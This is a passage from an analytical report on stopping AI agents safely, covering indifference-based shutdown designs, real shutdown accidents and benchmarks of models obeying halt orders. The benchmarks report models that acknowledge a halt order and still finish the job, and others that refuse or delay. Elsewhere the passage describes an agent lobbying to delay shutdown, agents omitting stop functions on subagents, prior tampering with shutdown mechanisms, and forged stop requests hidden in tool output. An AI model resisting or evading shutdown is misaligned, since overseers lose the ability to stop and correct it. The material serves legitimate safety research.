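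For the crane software, the transformation gives the same answer as utility indifference. The estimates assume that the agent refuses to stop, so the safe-stop mode has no value in them. Leaving the mode out earns 100.1, and including it earns 100. Hudson's proof that the agent will accept an interruption halfway through an action has a similar drawback. In the formal definition, possible interruptions never change which actions are best. The agent therefore has no reason to resist being cut off during a lift or to choose a lift that it could safely stop partway through.

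Hudson relies on the original goal to make the agent keep people informed and make shutdown harmless. A designer could add a penalty to U_N for leaving machinery unprepared for shutdown, similar to Holtman's minimum standard.

One advantage of the method for a demanding shutdown is that nobody has to choose U_S in advance, because a stop order is a change of goal. People could send "lower the load and switch off" to an agent they distrust, or "brace the wall first" to one that has merely run out of money. They would still need to have made sure, months earlier, that the crane could carry out the order.

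### Subagents that have to stop too

Keeping control of everything the agent starts is a much bigger job than adding a safe-stop mode to one crane. By the end of a project, the agent may have set up separate programs to run the cranes, order materials and schedule the crew. Theorem 6 applies to each of these programs. An indifferent agent will leave out a program's stop function if doing so saves a minute.

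Causal indifference avoids this if U_S penalises subagents that keep running, because the agent always gives some weight to the case where somebody presses the button. Wentworth and Lorell's U_S planner would veto such subagents for the same reason. Holtman tested the problem by letting the factory agent build a second petrol line with or without a stop function, at the same cost. The agent with only the indifference correction had no preference. With the minimum standard added, it chose the line it could stop.

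Reducing the correction to 90% of its full size also made the agent choose the stoppable line, because it then gave some weight to what would happen after the button was pressed. But it started lobbying a little to delay the press. An agent that cares about what happens after a press has at least some reason to care whether the press happens, unless the designer finds a way to separate the two concerns.

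All of this works only for subagents that U_S can detect. Holtman describes a subagent that builds petrol engines instead of complete cars. The shutdown goal counts only complete cars, so the agent has no reason to give this subagent a stop function, and it would keep building engines after the button is pressed. On the building site, a U_S that checks only whether the cranes have stopped could miss a program that keeps ordering steel.

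Other designs define the subagents directly. Nayebi has every new agent inherit the same ranked aims. This works for copies of the agent but not for a crane controller, which has no aims to rank. Hudson's extended version penalises any action that creates an agent which won't accept changes, and assumes a known list of such actions. For a rough short-term list, Hudson suggests actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction, which would leave out ordinary software for ordering steel.

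A broader definition would also cause problems. Holtman imagines that the factory agent has funded a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After the button is pressed, the agent would probably stop paying, but it is much less clear whether it should disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests using property rights to set the boundary, so that "stop" means reducing motion and energy use in whatever the agent owns. This definition would leave the club alone, but it would also count a beam hanging motionless from a crane as a successful stop.

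Holtman's most practical suggestion is to remove the agent's incentive to leave out the stop function, without changing its utility function. Theorem 6 applies only when leaving out the stop function saves the agent something. If suppliers charged less for crane software with a tested safe-stop mode than for software without one, even an indifferent agent would buy the safe-stop version to put up the building more cheaply.

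## How real shutdown procedures have caused harm

A crane's tested safe-stop mode can still hurt somebody if the site is in a state the tests did not cover. Reactors, trading systems and driverless cars have all had accidents during or after an attempt to make them safe, and official investigators have reconstructed some of these second by second. At Chernobyl, Fukushima, Knight Capital and Cruise, the trouble came from the stop procedures, or from what people assumed would be true when they used them. None of the machines involved had goals of its own or any reason to resist a stop.

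### Chernobyl: a stop that began by adding power

At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station pressed the emergency stop button. Three seconds later, alarms showed the reactor's power rising too fast. Nine seconds after the press, instruments registered rising pressure in the space around the core, a sign that channels holding the fuel had burst.

The button sent control rods down into the core. Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear chain reaction going, so inserting them should reduce the power. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how they could increase it instead. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing part. When the rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it.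 As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction there sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, or about 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water below it.

The effect was dangerous that night because the operators had pulled almost all the rods out. They were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running while it spun down after a power cut. During the preparations, the reactor's power had dropped unexpectedly to 30 megawatts, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. They withdrew more rods to raise the power, but reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. The plant's rules required a shutdown if the rods still in the core were equivalent to fewer than 15 standard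 rods. A calculation after the accident put the figure at 8.

A Soviet state commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, could not establish why the operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button. It found nothing in the earlier readings that required intervention. According to one calculation the commission relied on, the reactor's power rose about thirtyfold within seconds after the operator pressed the button. The damage jammed the control rods about halfway in.

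There is still some doubt about how much of the disaster the rods caused. The IAEA's advisers call the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and list other weaknesses that could have started a similar accident. One Soviet institute calculated that the surge from the rods was too small to damage the fuel without some further cause. The commission rejected this result, partly because small changes in the starting data could alter it greatly. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the calculations the commission preferred.

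The button was already the fastest stop available, so an immediate halt could not have been better. The commission thought that from about 00:30, almost an hour before the button was pressed, using the emergency system would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. The operators had also blocked an automatic stop that would have acted when the test began. The agency's advisers said in 1986 that this stop would have saved the reactor, but they withdrew the claim in 1992 because the stop would have inserted the same rods about half a minute earlier.

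The procedure assumed that enough rods would already be partly inserted, but nothing enforced this. The operating instructions did not explain that the emergency system depended on it. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rods' effect in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told other plants about it and said he would change the design, but did not. Apparently, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

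After the accident, the authorities raised the minimum from 15 rods to 30 and changed the rods' upper limit so that they always stayed 1.2 metres inside the core. A robot's backup controller works on the same principle when it blocks any movement that would leave the robot without a verified way to stop.

### Fukushima: a reactor that was off but still hot

When an earthquake struck Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the control rods at the Fukushima Daiichi plant worked as designed, and the three reactors then running shut down automatically. This ended the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept decaying and giving off heat. Decay heat is about 6% or 7% of a reactor's full heat output at the moment of shutdown, and still around 1% a few hours later. In a reactor with a full heat output of 2,400 megawatts, 1% is 24 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water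 an hour.

The earthquake had cut the plant's connection to the grid, so diesel generators ran the cooling systems. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Without enough cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted over the following days, and hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings.

The immediate halt was right, since a reactor that kept running would have produced far more heat. The mistake was relying on a power supply that the same disaster could cut off. The test at Chernobyl was meant to address part of this problem by using the turbine's remaining motion to run the pumps after a power cut. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without passing that test.

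A reactor that has just shut down is not yet in a safe state. It is like the wall on motorised props, which stands only while something keeps the motors running.

### Knight Capital: a repair that spread the fault

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 while its staff tried to repair a program that they could have disconnected. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

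The program was a router, which took in customers' orders and divided them into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the work.

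On 1 August, orders with the setting reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. An earlier software change had disabled the part of Power Peg that stopped it once a customer's order was complete, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

Senior staff saw unusual positions building up when the market opened. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code was still there, and orders with the setting kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

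Removing a recent change is a sensible response to many software faults, but it assumes that the earlier version was safe and will still be safe under current conditions. Knight's staff returned the seven servers to roughly their July state, but the incoming orders had changed since then. An impact measure that used the July software as its baseline would have wrongly rated the removal of the new code as reducing impact, because it brought the servers closer to that baseline.

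Disconnecting the router immediately would clearly have been better. The runaway trading lost an average of more than $10 million a minute, so a halt after five minutes might have avoided most of the loss. The router normally handled about 1% of US share trading, and its customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere, but that seems a small harm in comparison.

Disconnecting the router would still have left Knight with positions to close. By the end, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its own trades had already moved many of the prices. A trading agent should probably stop sending orders first and leave the positions to people or separate software, since the fault might also affect any trades the agent made to close them.

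Knight already had some of the parts for an automatic halt. One trading group had cut-offs that ended certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The account that collected the router's unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The main monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind during heavy trading. Another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

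### Cruise: a car that stopped and moved again

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

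These figures come from a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published, together with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two documents and examines what other designers could learn from them.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a safety feature that detected collisions and chose whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was. The choice depended on who or what else was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how serious the collision seemed. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest possible risk.

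The software had tracked the woman as she crossed the road, but its tracking became unreliable after the first car hit her. Just before the second impact, the sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system recorded a side impact, for which the programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane. It should have recorded a frontal impact, which would have led to an emergency stop.

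The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. If either the map or the record of the impact had been right, the car would probably have stayed still. The software did what its designers had specified for a different situation, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

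The car stopped because of a check for faults in its own systems, not because its software had recognised a person underneath. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn out of step with the others and triggered the check. Without it, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a place to stop.

An immediate halt would have been better, and Cruise updated its software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, warns in the recall notice that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. But the woman still needed somebody to free her. Koopman finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash, and when rescuers arrived, they had to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where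 it was.

A rule that cars should always stay put would cause other problems. Stalled robotaxis had already blocked streets in San Francisco that year, and others had obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of the blocked streets may have encouraged designers to make cars pull over quickly. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after a collision.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a short wait can be worthwhile. Suppose blocking a lane does 1 point of harm, dragging a person does 1,000, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that somebody is under the car. Pulling over immediately has an expected harm of 0.5, compared with 1 for staying put. But suppose the car first waits ten seconds, which does 0.01 points of harm, while a person checks the cameras, and then pulls over only if nobody is there. The total expected harm falls to 0.0105.

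This assumes the person checking can see what has happened. In the San Francisco crash, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, and one later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet. By then the car was already pulling over.

### Sorting the failures

Each accident involved more than one kind of failure. The table groups the failures into mistakes about the situation, harmful actions, the loss of something the procedure needed, and activity that went on too long.

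| Case | Wrong picture of the situation | Harmful action | Lost resources | Running on too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Operators had no current figure for the rods in the core | Rods first sped up the chain reaction | Rods jammed half-way in | No |
| Fukushima | Designers had planned for a smaller tsunami | None in the shutdown itself | Power for cooling | No |
| Knight Capital | Staff apparently blamed the new code | Removing it spread the fault to seven more servers | None | About 45 minutes of trading |
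| Cruise | Software recorded a side impact and used a faulty map | Car moved with a person underneath | None | About 7 seconds of further movement |

At Knight and Cruise, the harmful action followed directly from a mistake about the situation. Knight's removal of new code would have been reasonable if that code had been at fault, and the Cruise car's pulling over would have been reasonable if nobody had been under it. Better information could have prevented both errors even at the last moment. At Chernobyl, the operators would have needed better information much earlier, while they could still keep more rods in the core.

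An immediate halt would have helped at Knight and Cruise because both machines could stop doing harm as soon as they stopped acting. Knight's router would have sent no more orders once it was disconnected, and the Cruise car would not have dragged anyone if it had stayed still. A nuclear reactor cannot be made safe that quickly. On the building site, the steel orders can stop at once, but the beam and the wall still need support.

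Running too long is perhaps the easiest failure to guard against, since a cut-off can work without identifying the cause. Knight's $2 million limit could have ended the trading early if the firm had connected it to the router, and Cruise's wheel check stopped the car without detecting the woman. But a simple time limit would be a poor general solution. It would have come too late to prevent the first seconds of dragging, and at Fukushima, automatically ending the cooling would have caused the same kind of accident as the tsunami.

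### How far the cases apply to agents with goals

We cannot tell from these four accidents how often shutdown procedures fail, or whether a wind-down is usually more dangerous than a halt, because investigators write reports like these about shutdowns that end badly, and reactors have shut down safely many times. Cruise estimated that its collision system could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles when the accident happened, so the estimate may have been optimistic, though one accident is weak evidence.

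The cases are most useful as evidence about fixed routines, which can cause harm without having goals. They also show how easily people can dismiss a gap in a routine as too unlikely to matter. Many people thought the conditions for the rod problem at Chernobyl would never occur. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the San Francisco crash an "edge case", and the company decided the next day to keep its cars on the road while engineers developed a fix. It paused its whole driverless fleet more than three weeks later, after California suspended its permits.

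An agent with a shutdown goal might do better if it understood more of what was happening. It could infer from a missing pedestrian, a bump and a slipping wheel that somebody was probably under the car. But a good goal does not correct a false belief, so an agent that was penalized for blocking traffic and was certain it had only scraped something with its side would also have pulled over.

Such an agent, unlike the actual software, would also have a reason to bypass the wheel check if it expected the check to leave it blocking the road. In all four cases, the safeguards had to handle accidents and mistakes, but not machines trying to bypass them. A safeguard that worked under these conditions might fail against a capable agent, so the accidents probably show only part of what can go wrong.

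The people involved did have goals, so their behaviour is closer evidence of how AI agents might act. At Chernobyl, the operators wanted to complete the test and withdrew control rods to raise the power. This made the emergency system dangerous, but the commission could not tell whether they realised how serious the consequences were. They resembled the indifferent agent that leaves out the crane's safe-stop mode, in that ordinary work can make a stop useless without anyone wanting to defeat it.

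Better instructions might have persuaded the operators to keep more rods in the core, since their own lives were at risk. But the indifferent agent already knows what will happen without a safe-stop mode and still leaves it out.

Cruise's staff also had a strong interest in how people saw the accident, and their conduct is relevant to any agent that has to hand over its work. By the next morning, senior managers knew the car had dragged the woman, but staff kept telling reporters that it "came to a complete stop immediately". In their first meetings with state and federal road regulators, they did not mention the dragging and relied on a video that a poor internet connection interrupted.

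The law firm did not find that the staff had meant to mislead the regulators. But Cruise was the firm's client, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents the company as favourably as possible. Even by the firm's account, the staff did not mention the most important fact. An agent that hands over a building site will also describe its own work, so the owners need logs and inspections that the agent does not control.

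## Stopping today's software agents in the middle of a task

Most AI agents now in use work with files, messages and online accounts. Like AutoGPT, they call a language model repeatedly. An ordinary program, usually built with a kit called an agent framework, sends the model its task and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a web search or a payment form, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. The model does nothing between calls, so an operator can stop the agent by ending this loop.

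It is harder to stop what the loop has already started. Suppose an agent is arranging a business trip when its owner stops it. It has bought the flights, reserved a hotel and emailed the hotel about a late arrival. It is halfway through updating the expenses spreadsheet, has queued a payment for tonight, and has started a subagent to find a hire car. Ending the main loop leaves all of this behind:

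- The hotel has the email and may already be acting on it.
- The spreadsheet may show a new total above the old entries.
- The payment will go out tonight, because it is waiting in the bank's system.
- The subagent has its own loop and may go on to book a car.

### Actions that finish after the stop

Even the action in progress may not stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks with simple scripted tools and no language model. In all six, a tool could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This usually happened because the tool was running on a separate thread, which the framework could stop waiting for but could not interrupt. The owner of the travel agent might see the run reported as cancelled just before the airline charges them.

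Whether cancellation worked depended on details that an operator would rarely know. In three of the Python frameworks, tools written to regularly hand back control stopped cleanly, but the same kind of tool did not stop in LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Time limits were also unreliable. In three frameworks, actions took effect after the program had reported a timeout, and a fourth, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect. OpenAI's framework did not allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer.

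Restarting can cause further trouble. When LangGraph resumed a paused step, it ran the step again from the beginning, so anything the step had done before the pause happened twice. The travel agent could therefore book two sets of flights.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every outside action has to pass through. Once a run is cancelled, SoundGate blocks any of its actions that have not yet gone through. In the tests, it prevented every failure of this kind and added about a millisecond to each action. It works only if no tool can bypass it, and it can't undo an action it has already let through.

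### Undoing a task step by step

Database engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A database usually protects a task by treating it as a transaction, so either all of its changes take effect or none do. The database may lock records until the task ends, which is reasonable for a few milliseconds but not for several hours. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long task into short transactions and giving each one a compensating transaction that cancels its effect.

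If the steps are T1, T2 and so on, and their compensating steps are C1, C2 and so on, a task that stops after step j runs like this:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

For the business trip, the sequence might be:

1. T1 books the flights, and the system records the booking in a log.
2. T2 reserves the hotel, and the system records that too.
3. The owner stops the agent before T3, the car hire, has finished. If T3 is an ordinary database transaction, the database discards its partial changes.
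4. The system reads the log and runs C2, which cancels the hotel.
5. It then runs C1, which cancels the flights.

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, the hotel may have arranged an airport transfer to match the flight.

Compensation doesn't put everything back as it was. Suppose the plane had 10 free seats, the agent took one, and other customers then took three. Cancelling the agent's booking should raise the number of free seats from 6 to 7. Resetting it to 10 would put the other customers' seats back on sale. The airline may also keep a fee, and somebody who wanted the agent's seat may have bought a ticket elsewhere.

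This approach avoids much of the trouble that impact measures have with baselines. A programmer decides in advance what counts as undoing each step, so nobody has to work out how the world would look if the agent had done nothing. But somebody has to write a compensating step for every tool, and some actions have no good one. For example, the best way to compensate for a mistaken email may be to send a second one. It therefore makes sense to leave the hardest steps to reverse, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, until last.

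A compensating step can itself fail, for example if the hotel's website is down when C2 runs. The system can try again if repeating the step does no harm. It can safely cancel the same reservation twice, but it can't safely refund a customer twice. If retrying doesn't work, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest switching to an alternative version of the step, which here might mean emailing the hotel. If that fails too, a person has to fix the problem before the sequence can continue. Other users can keep working in the meantime because the unfinished task isn't locking any records.

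A strict sequence would also delay C1, the flight cancellation, until someone had dealt with the hotel. If the airline's fee rises by the hour, a designer may prefer to let independent compensating steps run separately. The person who takes over then needs to know which cancellations succeeded and how long is left to cancel the rest for free.

Replies can also be lost. If the connection fails just after the hotel accepts a reservation, the log records that T2 started but not whether it succeeded. The system must then ask the hotel whether the reservation exists, or send a cancellation that does nothing if it doesn't.

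Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system finishes an interrupted task from a saved point instead of undoing it. This may be less work after a computer crash if only the car is left to book, but after a stop order the agent would be continuing a task its owner had just told it to stop.

Compensation is especially useful for shutdown because the agent doesn't have to carry it out. If the log and the compensating steps are stored outside the agent, ordinary software can cancel the trip after the agent is off. This is probably the most practical form of Yudkowsky's abortable plan, at least for agents that work through a known set of tools.

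### A deleted plan that still affects the agent

Sometimes the owner wants the agent to drop a plan and carry on with a better one. Frameworks often handle this with a rollback, which removes the rejected plan from the transcript. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that the removed text can still influence what the agent does next.

As a language model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each piece of text. To save time, the server can store these numbers in what is called the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. If an application deletes part of the transcript but keeps using the old cache, the model still uses the deleted part.

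In the experiment, a model had to deliver a confidential file that only the finance desk was allowed to receive. While exploring a possible plan, it read text that named a different recipient. The application rejected that plan and removed it from the transcript. Zhang and Yang then gave the model the same final instruction with either the old cache or a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

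The experiment covered seven models with openly available weights, in nine variations each. The file went to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Replacing only the recipient's name in the old text with the same number of neutral tokens also eliminated the error, so the length of the cache was not the cause. This is strong evidence that the deleted text itself changed the decision. In seven of the 25 cases, that text had only stated a recipient, without telling the model to do anything.

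Two of the models failed in all nine variations, and three failed in none. LangGraph's own rollback feature restored the transcript correctly, but it was never designed to control the server's cache, and the file still went to the wrong place in 25 of 45 cases. Telling the models to distrust rejected content reduced this to 14.

The fault occurs only when an application keeps using one session's cache after a rollback. Many servers avoid the problem by matching cached work to the text of each new request. Zhang and Yang could not tell how commercial providers' hidden caches behave, and the models they tested were small by current standards. The repair takes little computation, since the server has to rebuild or trim the cache for only one session. But an owner who suspends an agent, deletes a bad instruction and resumes the agent should not assume that deleting the instruction from the transcript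 also removed it from the cache.

### Revoking authority before cleaning up

A server could avoid such mistakes by tracking which results still count. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how RETIRE, a system built at the chip company NVIDIA, does this with an approach called versioned execution.

RETIRE gives each attempt at a task a version number. Only the current version has authority, meaning permission for its output to reach the application or for its results to enter shared memory. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to change its plan while the model is still working on the old one. RETIRE then goes through five stages:

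1. *Advance* makes the new version current. The server now rejects all output from the old version, including text already waiting in a queue.
2. *Fence* stops the old version from launching more work and prevents it from writing to memory that the new version will use.
3. *Align* finds the completed work that both versions share, such as their reading of the same program files, and checks that it is safe to reuse.
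4. *Resume* starts the new version from that shared work.
5. *Reclaim* frees the old version's remaining memory once nothing is using it.

The old run therefore loses its authority at once, although its last calculations may take longer to finish.

Zhang and colleagues compared RETIRE with the ordinary abort command in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. In 18 trials, applications received a total of 170 tokens (short pieces of text) from already aborted runs with the ordinary command, and none with RETIRE. When a model was partway through a long input, RETIRE cut the time to fence off the old run from 3.2 seconds to 0.13. The whole change of plan, including the new run's own work, took 9.9 seconds instead of 14.6. In a separate test that combined fast cancellation with reuse of shared work, the wait for the new run's first token fell by a median of 17%.

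The difference was larger when changes came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes in a month of coding-agent interruptions, which included 24 changes of plan. Over three trials, ordinary aborts let through 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. With RETIRE, no obsolete tokens got through and all nine final plans produced output. When nobody changed the plan, RETIRE slowed the model's writing by about 1%.

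RETIRE controls output and memory on the model's server, and leaves outside actions to the agent's framework. It can stop an agent from requesting a hotel for a cancelled plan, but can't cancel a booking the agent has already made. A gate like Khan's could apply the same principle to tools, with compensating steps to handle actions that had already gone through.

Revoking an agent's permissions immediately works well on a server because leftover memory does no harm until the server reclaims it. But a beam can't safely be left hanging from a crane's hook, so unless other software could lower it, the agent would have to keep a narrow permission to operate the crane.

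### Asking a model to stop

These methods act on the software around the model. Researchers have also tested whether models stop when told to, but different tests have different rules for what an agent may do after the order.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, interrupted models during a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and workload. After the first or second command, the model received an order to halt, either in the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, stopped in none of 40 runs. They never acknowledged the order when it was in the output. When it was a separate message, they always acknowledged it but still finished the job.

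Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order was in the command output, so the failure was not universal. All three models are now old. Ignoring an order in a tool's output is not clearly a mistake, since attackers hide false instructions there. Acknowledging an order in the conversation and then continuing the task is harder to excuse.

Munirathinam also added a cut-off to the surrounding software, which ended the loop as soon as the halt order appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models. When only asked to stop, the same models did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them Gemini's. Munirathinam acknowledges that the cut-off's perfect score follows from its design, but the test does show that it worked with six real models.

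Under the written standard for the halt order, an agent may take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, and should report what it has done. But the test counts a run as stopped only if the agent issues no further commands. This made little difference here because the agent was only reading information. If an agent were halted partway through a database update, repairing the damage would count against it in the test, and the cut-off would prevent the repair altogether.

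### Signed orders and requests for delay

Biyani and colleagues' test, ShutdownMod, covers newer models and a wider range of work. It cuts off a recording of an agent's work at some point and adds a shutdown request. The model can stop, delay, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request is genuine. The test used 50 tasks from each of three collections of programming work, with six versions of the request at each of ten points in a task, for a total of 63,000 trials across seven models.

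Refusal rates were low overall but varied considerably between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of tests on one collection, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three collections. The signature seems to have reduced refusals. In a smaller run without it, Qwen's rate on the same collection rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's from zero to 23%.

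Without signatures, models may also obey false orders. Biyani and colleagues hid unsigned shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A false order would do more damage if it also triggered a wind-down. For example, an attacker could make the travel agent cancel the whole trip. A system that undoes work when told to stop therefore needs a reliable way to check who sent the order.

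ShutdownMod counts only a decision to terminate as stopping. A model may check the signature first, but asking for a delay counts as non-compliance, whatever the reason. In one case, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, verified the request, then asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In the tests based on real developers' conversations, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that the researchers classified chose "delay" while accepting the order and mentioning no unfinished work. Some of these models may have misunderstood the options.

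The results therefore probably overstate defiance a little. They also don't show whether a model would stop cleanly. The test replays recordings and doesn't run any commands, so a model gets full marks for terminating even if it would have left a file half-written. In other experiments, models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, but ShutdownMod gives them no opportunity to do so.

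### Pausing, saving and reporting

A broader set of safety tests, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), allows the agent to do more after a stop order. It contains 1,072 simulated scenarios, 67 of them about interruptions. Those 67 include warehouse transport, medicine dispensing and construction equipment. In each one, the agent receives a clear signal to stop or pause before its next operation. Another language model, playing a user, then presses it to continue, perhaps by saying that the job is nearly done.

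After the signal, the agent may inspect the situation, pause or hold the work, cancel queued operations, save its progress, report its status and ask for permission to resume. It fails if it carries out a queued operation, publishes results or resumes without permission. It also fails if it says it has paused but keeps using its tools.

Four language models judged the results. According to one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, 12 models failed 12.3% of the time on average. Most of the failures came from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model that failed 91% of the time. The other 11 averaged about 5%. GPT-4o-mini failed in 7.5% of runs, although it had never stopped in Munirathinam's test. The clearer stop signal and the wider choice of acceptable responses may both have helped.

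These rates are rough because the judge models sometimes disagreed sharply. In a related category, resistance to correction, Llama 4 Maverick found failures in 85% of runs, while GPT-5.4, the main judge, rated the category among the less risky.

The tests reward quite different behaviour after a stop order:

| Test | Counts as safe or compliant | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Munirathinam | Issuing no more commands | Any further command, even a repair |
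| ShutdownMod | Terminating, with or without a signature check | Delaying, refusing or continuing the task |
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | Inspecting, pausing, holding, cancelling, saving, reporting or asking to resume | Carrying out queued work, publishing results or resuming without permission |

The travel agent could cancel tonight's payment and report its bookings under the rules of ForesightSafety-SAGE, but it would fail Munirathinam's test if it used a command to do so. Even ForesightSafety-SAGE's more permissive list suits some jobs badly. A crane controller would seem to pass if it held a beam in the air and reported this, but it might fail for carrying out a queued operation if it lowered the beam. None of these tests measures whether an agent can bring something dangerous to a safe state, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent could manage a wind-down.

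Jia and colleagues suggest a control that, as soon as a stop order arrives, disables the tools an agent would use to continue its task. Such a control could keep available the tools for pausing, saving and reporting. This seems better than relying on the model's judgement alone, and it gives the agent more opportunity to stop safely than an immediate cut-off does. Somebody would still have to decide in advance which tools to disable and which to keep.

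### Stop requirements in law and industry

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or manage critical infrastructure. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. Stopping at once may be enough for a program that ranks job applicants, but a system that controls an electricity network might have to transfer control first.

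Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the company's controls on its most advanced models from training to public release, including a faster and simpler kind of stop for its own research. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the main points. OpenAI trains these models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research jobs, a central system can end the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

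Thirty-five seconds is quick for a person, but an agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time. Inside a sealed research environment, those actions should have little effect on anyone outside, and a safe stop may require little more than ending the output. But if the travel agent were stopped with the same control, its flights would still be booked and tonight's payment would still go out.

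## Why a wind-down needs an off switch of its own

The owner of the travel agent might want it to cancel the flights and tonight's payment before it shuts down. This wind-down is a new task, which the agent could do badly, for example by cancelling a colleague's trip as well. The owner would then need a second, separate stop to end the wind-down. On the building site, someone who sees the agent lowering the beam onto a parked van needs that second stop within seconds.

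An agent that is winding down still has a goal, U_S, which it pursues as it pursued U_N before. A second stop would prevent it from finishing.

### The shutdown problem with U_S in place of U_N

Some published versions of the shutdown problem are general enough to cover a second stop. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, describes an AI that follows an "on-goal" until somebody presses a button and an "off-goal" afterwards. Its argument does not depend on what the off-goal is, and Arbital's switch problem is just as general. A designer can therefore treat U_S as the on-goal and a halt as the off-goal.

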